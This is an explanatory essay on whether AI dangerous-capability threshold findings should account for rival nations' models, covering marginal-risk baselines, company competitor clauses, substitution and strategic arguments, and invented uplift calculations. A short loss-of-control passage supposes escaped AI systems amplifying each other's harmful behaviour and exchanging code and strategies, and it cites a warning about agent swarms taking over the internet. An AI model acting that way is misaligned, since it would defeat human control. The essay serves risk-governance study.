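# Whether AI Threshold Findings Should Be Blind to Rival Nations' Progress

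## What a threshold finding is and where a rival nation can enter it

AI companies and government institutes test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Many companies also set in advance a level of ability or risk that calls for special measures. A threshold finding is an evaluator's formal statement that a model has or has not reached such a level. People disagree about whether that finding should rest only on evidence about the tested model, or also on whether China or another rival nation has a similar model. A rival-blind finding ignores other nations' models, including those they are about to have.

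A US evaluator might test a new American model and conclude that it gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, and officials might answer that a Chinese model can already do the same. The conditions for such an exchange existed in June 2026. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had just drawn praise in Silicon Valley for matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself. The Trump administration was still debating how to release two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns.

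If the officials are right about the Chinese model, their answer could mean either that the American model has not crossed the line after all, or that it has and the government should let the company release it anyway. Several distinct judgements lie between a test and a decision, so which conclusion follows, if either does, depends on what the evaluator and the officials are each judging.

### From a test result to a decision

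A test result records what a model did under set conditions. In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's AI evaluation body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model was able to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

A capability judgement uses more than a test score to estimate what a model could do for a particular person outside the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a skill as a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The usual measure is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when a model helps. Uplift on one part of a task may not carry over to the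 whole. In a study CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. An evaluator who had seen only the protocol study would probably have judged those models more dangerous than one who had seen both.

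A risk judgement also considers how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, roughly the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. On this definition, the risk from a model can change with the conditions of deployment even if the model stays the same. This is one reason a foreign model's existence might matter to a risk judgement, even though it cannot change what the domestic model did in the test.

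Evaluators can express risk as absolute risk, the total risk of harm, or as marginal risk, the risk that a model adds over a baseline. The baseline can be no AI at all, the models available on a fixed date, or the best model already available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability.

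A threshold finding compares one of these judgements with a line set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, describes two thresholds that companies typically apply in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the company added no safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse, theft or unsafe behaviour. Companies then use an acceptable deployment threshold to decide whether the model is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place. "The model has crossed the threshold" can therefore refer to the model's abilities or to the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In either case, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources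 would reach the same determination.

The last step is the response decision, which is whether to halt, restrict, add safeguards or allow release. Developers can respond differently to similar capabilities. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 about as capable of carrying out a cyberattack as Anthropic's Mythos, if slightly worse. Anthropic gave only around 40 organisations access to Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI put strict guardrails on its public models and gave only vetted cyber defenders access to versions with fewer guardrails.

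Older fields of risk management use a similar sequence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in separating risk analysis from risk evaluation. Analysis estimates consequences and likelihood, and evaluation then compares that estimate with criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Mitigation comes after both. The criteria are set earlier, in a planning stage, so a choice about rivals can enter the process long before anyone runs a test.

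A developer can take every step itself, from the first test to the release, and largely does under the companies' voluntary frameworks. Outside evaluators and government institutes usually supply test results and capability judgements. The US counterpart of UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026 the two institutes jointly judged, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models with strong cyber abilities. This is a capability judgement about a rival's model, which is separate from deciding what any government should do about that model.

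Elected officials and their appointees can decide how to respond to a finding, and they can also control what the public learns about the earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, though CAISI kept evaluating models internally. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the administration has since asked leading companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a rival's progress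 counted in a US government finding.

### Four places where a rival can enter

A rival nation's progress can first enter a threshold finding through the definition of the threshold. Under the framework that Meta published in February 2025, a model reaches the critical level only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Once a Chinese model can enable the same scenario, the American model arguably no longer meets the definition, however well it scores. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that most company frameworks measure how far a model "uniquely" enables harm, often by comparing it with existing open or closed models.

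A rival nation's models can also affect a finding through the baseline, even if the threshold contains no word like "uniquely". To judge whether a model gives "substantial uplift to a criminal group", for example, an evaluator must decide what tools the group would have without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline of no significant AI use, which excludes all models, foreign or domestic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A powerful Chinese model would become part of a post-AI baseline once it was available, and the same test result could then indicate a much smaller marginal risk. The second paper also reviewed company policies and found that developers are inconsistent about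 which type of baseline they use.

Another question is whether models that do not exist yet should count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) left open whether estimates should include systems that a company expects from its competitors, and warned that including them might lead each company to act recklessly because it assumes the others will. One such expectation came from Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who predicted on social media in June 2026 that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. An evaluator who includes expected models in the baseline has to decide how much weight to give a prediction like Tang's.

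A rival's progress can also influence a finding when the test results are uncertain. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections even though it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold for them. Williams and colleagues cite the case to show how difficult it is to assess even one's own model. An evaluator with the same doubt, who believes that a Chinese laboratory already has an equal model, might instead report that the threshold has not been crossed. This influence would be hard to see from outside, because the definition and the baseline could both leave out rivals, and the written finding need not mention China.

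Finally, a rival can affect the decision about how to respond to a finding. Several companies' policies include a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards when another developer has a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed this if OpenAI could rigorously confirm the other developer's position and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Lowering the safeguards would not alter the finding about OpenAI's own model.

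Findings and responses are harder to separate in practice than on paper. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the strictness of measures on how a release compares with the best closed models. Releases above that frontier would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Those well below it would get simplified evaluation. But findings come from evaluation. If a rival's closed model raised the frontier, a domestic release might fall into a lighter tier, and the reduced testing could miss dangerous abilities.

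A policy can therefore be blind to rivals in some of these places and not others. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of risk before safeguards, so later progress by a rival could not shrink the measured risk. But the same policy had a competitor clause for the safeguards it would then require. Meta's definition builds the comparison into the threshold, so forbidding officials to consider rivals afterwards would not make the finding blind. For a finding to be rival-blind, the evaluator has to keep rivals out of the definition, the baseline and the handling of doubt. Whether the people who decide on the response may consider rivals is a separate choice.

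The company provisions quoted here refer to other models, other developers or "another actor" regardless of nationality, so a laboratory in Hangzhou counts the same as one in San Francisco. When the dispute is about rival nations, it also involves considerations that a company's policy does not have to settle, such as military advantage.

### Less dangerous, or more costly to stop

The officials' answer in the opening case contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that the Chinese model makes the American model less dangerous. On this reasoning, an attacker whom the American developer turns away can use the Chinese model instead, so releasing the American model adds little harm. This claim is about the hazard, so evidence about attackers and their tools, such as whether attackers know of the Chinese model and can run it, could support or undermine it.

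The other claim is that the Chinese model gives the United States more to lose by stopping. If the American company halts while its Chinese competitor continues, the United States may lose commercial ground, military advantage or time to prepare. An open-source security researcher described a version of this worry to Axios, saying that as Chinese models improve, restricting access to the best US systems could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what is coming. This argument bears on how to respond to the danger the American model poses, but it doesn't change how large that danger is.

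Company policies show how easily the claims can be confused. Anthropic and OpenAI justify their competitor clauses by arguing that lowering their own safeguards would add little to a risk that someone else has already created. Williams and colleagues suspect that competitive disadvantage may also matter to companies, though they found no framework that says so explicitly. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer, because its discussion of how to measure risk also raises competitive disadvantage, noting that a baseline fixed at one date "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards".

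Either claim can be true while the other is false. If the hazard claim is correct, it bears on the risk judgement and therefore on any threshold that refers to marginal risk. The cost claim, if correct, bears on the response decision.

### What kind of model the rival has

"China has one too" can describe different situations. The rival's model may be open-weight, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matches closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it or watch how people use it, and users who host it themselves can circumvent its safeguards, as NIST (2026) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that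 Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Even so, the White House told US companies in August 2026 that its new testing framework would not cover such models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

The developer of a closed commercial model controls the only interface to it and can refuse requests, close accounts or exclude foreign customers. Its government can also intervene. ChinaTalk cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. How much a closed Chinese model helps an attacker abroad therefore depends on decisions by its developer and the Chinese government, which can change quickly. Moonshot, for example, released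 Kimi K3 as a closed model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27.

The rival may also have models it has not released, held in a company's laboratory, a ministry or the armed forces. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it is "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios for a Chinese counterpart to Mythos, the model stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and the outside world hears only rumours of it.

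A rival's model can support the two claims to different degrees. A criminal group cannot use a secret military model in place of an American one, so the secret model gives almost no support to the claim that releasing the American model adds little danger. It may still be a strong reason to think that an American halt would harm the United States. An open-weight model is at least a possible substitute for anyone with the hardware and skill to run it, while the harm from an American halt depends on how far the model's developer and the Chinese state can turn it to their advantage.

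## How the comparison model changes the result

Evaluators calculate marginal risk by subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

Evaluators often measure something easier than the two risks, such as the share of people who complete a harmful task, and the difference is then uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that evaluators should measure uplift in studies with people, whereas current safety tests rely mostly on static benchmarks, outside annotators and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

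### The baselines in use

The simplest baseline is a person without AI. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that studies of weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model, openly or implicitly, with what people can find through internet search. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead estimates the baseline from case studies, expert feedback and how often similar events have happened. Neither method applies easily to loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its operators' control, because that risk does not exist without AI.

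Comparing a model with people is a different exercise. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) discusses such comparisons, called human baselines. A model could beat an expert on a test and still be little help to a novice, so a finding about uplift needs evidence about people using the model.

An evaluator can also compare a new model with the technology of a fixed date, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did with 2023 technology. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* counts 2023-level technology as "pre-AI", although the public could already use GPT-4 that year. "Pre-AI" can therefore cover two slightly different comparisons, one with no AI and one with early chatbots.

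Some developers compare a new model with their own previous one. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers only the "incremental risk" that Muse Spark Contemplating adds to an earlier model, Muse Spark, by reasoning longer and using several agents at once. Meta ran a subset of the earlier tests and concluded that the new model stayed within its "moderate or lower risk" threshold. That conclusion depends on the earlier assessment being right.

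The remaining baseline is the best model already available, whoever made it, and it is the only one a rival nation can change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* pointed out that it is also unclear whether such a baseline includes the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own, the company can raise the baseline for its next model by releasing its current one.

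### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator measures how often novices complete a hazardous task. Without AI, 5% succeed. The success rate is 8% with a model from 2023, 28% with a rival nation's open-weight model, and 31% with the new domestic model. The policy sets the threshold at an uplift of at least 10 percentage points but doesn't name a baseline.

| Baseline | Success under the baseline | Success with the domestic model | Uplift | Finding |
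|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 31% | 26 points | Crossed |
| 2023 model | 8% | 31% | 23 points | Crossed |
| Rival's open-weight model | 28% | 31% | 3 points | Not crossed |

Three evaluators could agree on every measurement, make no arithmetic errors, and still disagree about the finding. In the last row, "not crossed" means only that the domestic model adds little to what the rival's model already gives. Novices who use the domestic model still succeed about six times as often as novices without AI, so the finding does not mean that the model is of little help to them. The last row also assumes that novices who lacked the domestic model would use the rival's.

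A domestic model can produce the same result. Suppose the developer's own previous model had already brought novices to 25%. The new model gives 6 points of uplift over that one and again falls short of the threshold. Anyone who objects to counting a rival's model because it moves the baseline should also object to counting the developer's own earlier releases.

The result also depends on whether the increase in risk is measured as a difference or a ratio. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating it as a difference from the baseline rather than a percentage of it, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Some companies have used ratios anyway. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, one threshold of the AI developer Magic is at least a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to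 discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Even with the same baseline, a model that raised a novice's success rate from 0.1% to 1% would meet a tenfold threshold but miss a 10-percentage-point one, because it adds only 0.9 points.

### Why evaluators subtract a baseline

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a framework for assessing this risk, meaning how much risk open models add beyond what closed models and non-AI sources already pose. The comparison matters because a model can give an alarming answer that anyone could also find with a search engine. Withholding the model would not protect anyone from that information, and an evaluator who ignored the search engine would blame the model for a danger that already existed.

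This reasoning is sound and has spread well beyond open-weight models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers company safety frameworks most useful for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

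The same argument seems to cover a foreign open-weight model, since an attacker who can download it can use it as readily as a search engine. The original comparison with closed models also shows that the baseline was never limited to older technology. But people have lived with search engines for decades and broadly accept the risk, whereas a rival's model may be a few weeks old and nobody may have judged its risk acceptable. Subtracting the rival's model could still give a correct estimate of what the domestic model adds, but the estimate wouldn't show whether the risk the rival's model had already created was tolerable.

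European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues explain that its GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", forbids a new system to be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Comparing a new AI model with the most risk-enabling models available instead makes it look safer the more dangerous those models are. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

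### Fixed and moving baselines

In its 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum contrasts "static historical standards" with "marginal risk assessments". The names can be confusing because both methods compare a model with a baseline. A static standard fixes that baseline at a past date, such as 2023, while a marginal assessment updates it when other developers release new models.

Under a static standard, a developer sets its risk threshold once and never adjusts it. The Forum credits this approach with consistency and clear benchmarks, but warns that real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose that, in the invented example, better conventional tools raised the success rate of novices without AI from 5% to 20%. An evaluator who kept the old figure would wrongly attribute that 15-point increase to the domestic model. The Forum also doubts that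 developers could keep to a static standard without industry-wide or international rules on risk.

A moving baseline avoids this error because it reflects what is possible now. Its main weakness is what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many releases each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal. An irresponsible developer can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. The Forum does not choose between the baselines, but one approach it suggests is for developers to commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem's and to share information about their safeguards. This would keep any one developer's standards from falling below the rest, but standards could still weaken across the whole ecosystem.

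Jide Alaga and Michael Chen examined the same choice in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, a 2025 workshop paper. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* appears to be a version of that paper. It warns that each model can look safe against a post-AI baseline while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which type of baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. That last step requires an estimate of the total risk, because a series of comparisons with the latest model never shows it.

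*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new language model with other available ones could help assess the marginal risk of releasing it. But it warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It is strictest about open-weight models, and calls basing each release on a comparison with the previous one "bad risk management policy".

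These arguments support using a moving baseline to measure what one release would change and a fixed baseline to measure how far risk has risen. A threshold meant to limit the danger from a model's abilities needs the fixed baseline, corrected for changes unrelated to AI. With a moving baseline, the same abilities could cross the threshold in January but not in June because someone else had released a similar model in between.

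### Thresholds that require a unique cause

A threshold's definition can also include the comparison. In its 2025 framework, Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario the company considered potentially catastrophic. Meta committed to stopping development if a model reached the critical level and the company could not mitigate the risk.

A model qualified for the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without it. If attackers can also use an equivalent model from a rival, neither model qualifies, even though the scenario would be impossible if both disappeared. A second equivalent model can therefore never qualify, and once it is available, the first would no longer qualify either. Only a model that enables something the others cannot would still qualify.

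The Frontier Model Forum's description supports this reading. The Forum understands Meta to be looking for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not already achieve. But Williams and colleagues caution that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Courts have faced the same problem with harms that have several sufficient causes. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could argue that its failure to protect him made no difference, because the other four would have made him ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. The example shows that a serious harm can have several contributors, none of whom made a difference individually. It doesn't prove that AI thresholds should follow the same rule, because liability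 assigns blame after a harm and a threshold is meant to prevent one.

Combining probabilities has a similar effect. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that marginal risk has become an institutional concept that justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The discussion there considers three developers with independent chances of 80% each. If 80% is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 96% with two developers and 99.2% with three. The third developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, although on its own it would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe.

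In April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced that the Advanced AI Scaling Framework would replace the 2025 framework, calling it a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". Under the new framework, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels" for release in its own assistant. That wording doesn't settle whether a model must still be a unique cause to count as critical. The "uniquely enable" test therefore remains useful as an example of how a causal threshold works, but it may no longer be Meta's policy.

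### What a finding has to state

Reviews from 2026 suggest that readers can seldom work out the baseline from a company's policy alone. Ziosi and colleagues warn that benchmarking against competitors without a shared baseline may create a false sense of safety. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises company thresholds that use phrases like "sufficient uplift" without defining what the uplift is measured against. It adds that thresholds often leave unclear whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. The problem extends to risk tolerance, where *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% for defining its limits in terms that outsiders can verify.

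The finding itself should list the tools and models that the comparison group had, with versions and dates, and indicate whether any of the models were foreign. It should also include a description of the people and the task, and whether the models' safeguards were switched on. Wei and colleagues' reporting checklist for human baselines could serve as a starting point.

Most importantly, the evaluator should publish the result under each condition as well as the difference between them. In the invented example, the evaluator would report that 31% of novices completed the task with the domestic model, compared with 5% without AI and 28% with the rival's model. The evaluator would also report that the threshold is 10 points above the result without AI, and that the domestic model crossed it. An official who thinks the rival's model should count could still subtract 28% from 31% and get a difference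 of 3 points.

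## Two arguments for counting a rival's progress

In the invented example, counting the rival's model cut the measured uplift from 26 points to 3 and reversed the finding. People who want a rival's model to count usually defend one of the two claims from the opening case. The substitution argument supports the claim that the rival's model makes the domestic one less dangerous. The strategic argument supports the claim that the rival's model makes stopping more harmful.

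### The substitution argument at its strongest

The argument is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, so that attackers can get it, and about as capable as the domestic model at a harmful task. An attacker whom the domestic developer turns away would then switch to the rival's model, so restricting the domestic model would prevent little harm. The restriction would also deny defenders a tool, since security teams use the same abilities to find and repair software flaws. It could therefore leave the public less safe than a release would.

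Anthropic and OpenAI justify their competitor clauses with versions of this argument, as Williams and colleagues show in their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI wrote that such a developer could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Williams and colleagues find the reasoning intuitive, because a company may ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer. But they doubt that the conditions the reasoning depends on hold in practice.

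The premise about capability is already doubtful for the newest models. GLM-5.2 was compared with Opus 4.8, not with the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rival several months behind offers a substitute for the previous generation of American models but at most a partial one for the current generation, so an evaluator would still have to measure what the newer model adds.

### Awareness, switching and combined use

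Even when two models are equally capable, the risk of misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three but don't claim that the list is complete. They are considering a company that lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level, but the conditions also apply to a company that releases a model it could have held back.

Attackers must know about the rival's model. Williams and colleagues rate this condition "questionable", because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. An attacker may also choose a famous model over a more dangerous but little-known one. If the famous model's developer then lowers its safeguards, that attacker becomes more likely to succeed, even though a riskier model was available.

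Switching must also take little money or effort. The brief again rates this "questionable", though it says this is probably true in most cases. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some skill to set up, whereas a closed model needs only an account. An attacker who already uses the domestic model doesn't need to switch if its developer relaxes the safeguards.

The last condition is that using the two models together gives an attacker no extra help. Williams and colleagues rate this "unlikely" to hold, citing research by Jones and others on combining models. An attacker might give the harmless-looking technical parts of a task to the stronger model and the openly malicious parts to the one with weaker safeguards. The rival's model would then make the domestic model more useful to the attacker, contrary to what the substitution argument assumes.

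These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements of how attackers behave, and the brief was not formally peer reviewed. The doubt about awareness has also weakened for some models since October 2025. A Chinese model that Silicon Valley praises in public and American firms use widely is well known, though an attacker could know that it writes good code without knowing whether it would help with a pathogen. The doubt about combined use applies whether or not a model is well known, and the spread of capable open-weight models gives attackers more combinations to try.

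### How many attackers would switch

The earlier example assumed either that no novice would use the rival's model or that all of them would. In reality some would and some wouldn't. Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts at a harmful task. As before, 5% succeed without AI, 28% with the rival's model and 31% with the domestic one. Let *s* be the share who would use the rival's model if they could not use the domestic one, and assume that the rest would go without AI. Once the developer releases the domestic model, everyone uses it. Then:

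successes added = 31 − [28 × *s* + 5 × (1 − *s*)] = 26 − 23 × *s*

| Share who would use the rival's model | Successes without the domestic model | Successes with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 31 | 26 |
| 70% | 19.6 + 1.5 = 21.1 | 31 | 9.9 |
| All | 28 | 31 | 3 |

In the middle row, 70 attackers succeed 28% of the time, for 19.6 successes, and the other 30 succeed 5% of the time, for 1.5. Releasing the domestic model raises the total from 21.1 to 31.

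The example policy set its threshold at 10 percentage points. The domestic model narrowly misses the threshold if 70% of attackers would switch, but crosses it if 69% would, because the release then adds 10.1 successes. No evaluator can estimate the behaviour of would-be attackers to within one percentage point, so a finding that depends on this number would be mostly a guess about people, however carefully the model was tested.

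The calculation also leaves out two effects that Williams and colleagues describe. Publicity about an easy-to-use domestic model could attract attackers who would not otherwise have tried. If the release raised the number of attempts from 100 to 120, there would be 37.2 successes instead of 31, and the release would account for 16.1 of them in the 70% case. Attackers might also do better with both models than with either alone. If the pair gave a 40% success rate, releasing the domestic model would add 12 successes even if every attacker would otherwise have used the rival's model. Either effect, at these sizes, would put the model back over the threshold.

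### Which attackers could switch

The share who would switch also depends on the kind of attacker. A terrorist group cannot use a foreign army's closed model, so *s* is zero for that group, however capable the model is. If the group made the 100 attempts in the example, releasing the domestic model would add 26 successes, the same number as if the military model did not exist.

The army's own hackers, by contrast, already have a model of that strength, so the release of an American equivalent may add little to what they can do. An evaluator who averaged the increase in danger across both kinds of attacker could hide a large increase from terrorists behind a small one from a state. A government could share its model with a group it supports, or someone could steal the weights, but an evaluator would need evidence of such a transfer, not just a report that the model exists.

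### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Substitution is most plausible for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one adequate model, so a second like it may add little. People usually have this case in mind when they say a dangerous model is "already out there".

Accidents are different because nobody seeks out the harm. Williams and colleagues give as examples models that worsen a user's mental health, assist a suicide attempt or offer bad medical advice. The total harm depends on how many people use a faulty model. If a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and a domestic one with the same fault gains another 10 million, about twice as many people are at risk. The increase would be smaller if some of the domestic users had switched from the rival's chatbot, because they were already at risk. Williams and colleagues think structural risks, which come from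 the way models reshape institutions and incentives, might also grow with each additional deployment.

The argument is weakest for loss of control. Suppose that a rival's system has a 1% chance of causing such an event and the domestic system has a 1% chance too. If the two chances are independent, the probability of at least one event is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

The domestic system has almost doubled the risk, because the rival's system keeps its own 1% chance of failing whatever the domestic developer does, and no attacker is choosing between the two. The total risk would be lower if both systems tended to fail in the same circumstances. It could also be higher if several escaped systems amplified each other's harmful behaviour or exchanged code and strategies, as Williams and colleagues warn they might.

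This limits what the substitution argument could contribute to the American debate of September 2026. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within six to twelve months AI could be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. A similar Chinese system would not make an American one safer in that respect. An evaluator who accepts the substitution argument for cyberattacks or weapons would therefore have no reason to apply it to a loss-of-control threshold.

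### Defenders can switch too

Another part of the substitution argument is that restricting the domestic model hurts defenders. The security researcher who raised this worry with Axios uses frontier models to track how abilities such as persuasion, social engineering and finding software flaws are developing. Researchers like him would be less able to do this without access to the newest models.

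But the premise that the restriction hurts defenders more than attackers is in tension with the others. If the rival's model is as capable as the domestic one and easy to get, defenders can use it too, and they lose as little from the restriction as attackers do. The premise holds only if defenders find it harder to switch than attackers do. That may be true of a bank or a ministry that refuses to run Chinese software on its networks, since a criminal would have no such objection. Anyone who relies on the argument should be able to show that the defenders in question would find switching harder.

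A developer can also restrict a model without cutting off defenders, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. And defenders have other tools. Axios reported in June 2026 that researchers could already, without using such models, find many of the flaws Mythos was finding. It also reported that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos on several tasks, though a company's claim about its own product deserves some caution. Together, these points suggest that any loss to defenders depends on how the developer restricts the model.

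### The strategic argument and the people who make it

The strategic argument starts from the view that the United States and China are competing for a lead in AI that matters to national security. If an American company stops and its Chinese competitors don't, the United States loses part of its lead. It may also lose defensive capacity, because a country that is ahead can look for weaknesses in its own systems before a rival has the tools to exploit them. And it may lose influence over standards, since foreign governments and companies that build on Chinese models have less reason to follow American rules.

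Technology companies made the argument well before the disputes of 2026. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to about 2017. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

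David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar from January 2025 to March 2026, has used the argument against a halt. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he told CBS News in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Trump had made a similar argument a day earlier, after Amodei called for a slowdown. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help address the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but did not want the country to lose its edge.

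The fullest official statement comes from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In October 2026 Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new group that coordinates federal policy on advanced AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He said that not being first "increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would make the government better able to deal with them. Asianet Newsable reports that after the group's first meeting he named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors alongside China and told CNBC "we need to stay ahead of them". He added that the country had to "lead responsibly".

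Frances Townsend, a former White House adviser on counterterrorism and homeland security, has made the case from outside the government. An article listed under her and Joseph Dunford's names on The Daily Signal's *Frances Townsend* page describes a race for technological supremacy in which "the margin is razor-thin". In December 2026 she followed it with an op-ed on Clayton's group, which RealClearPolitics links to under the headline *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026). The president still maintained at that time that nobody can put the brakes on AI development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report on the group's talks with AI companies.

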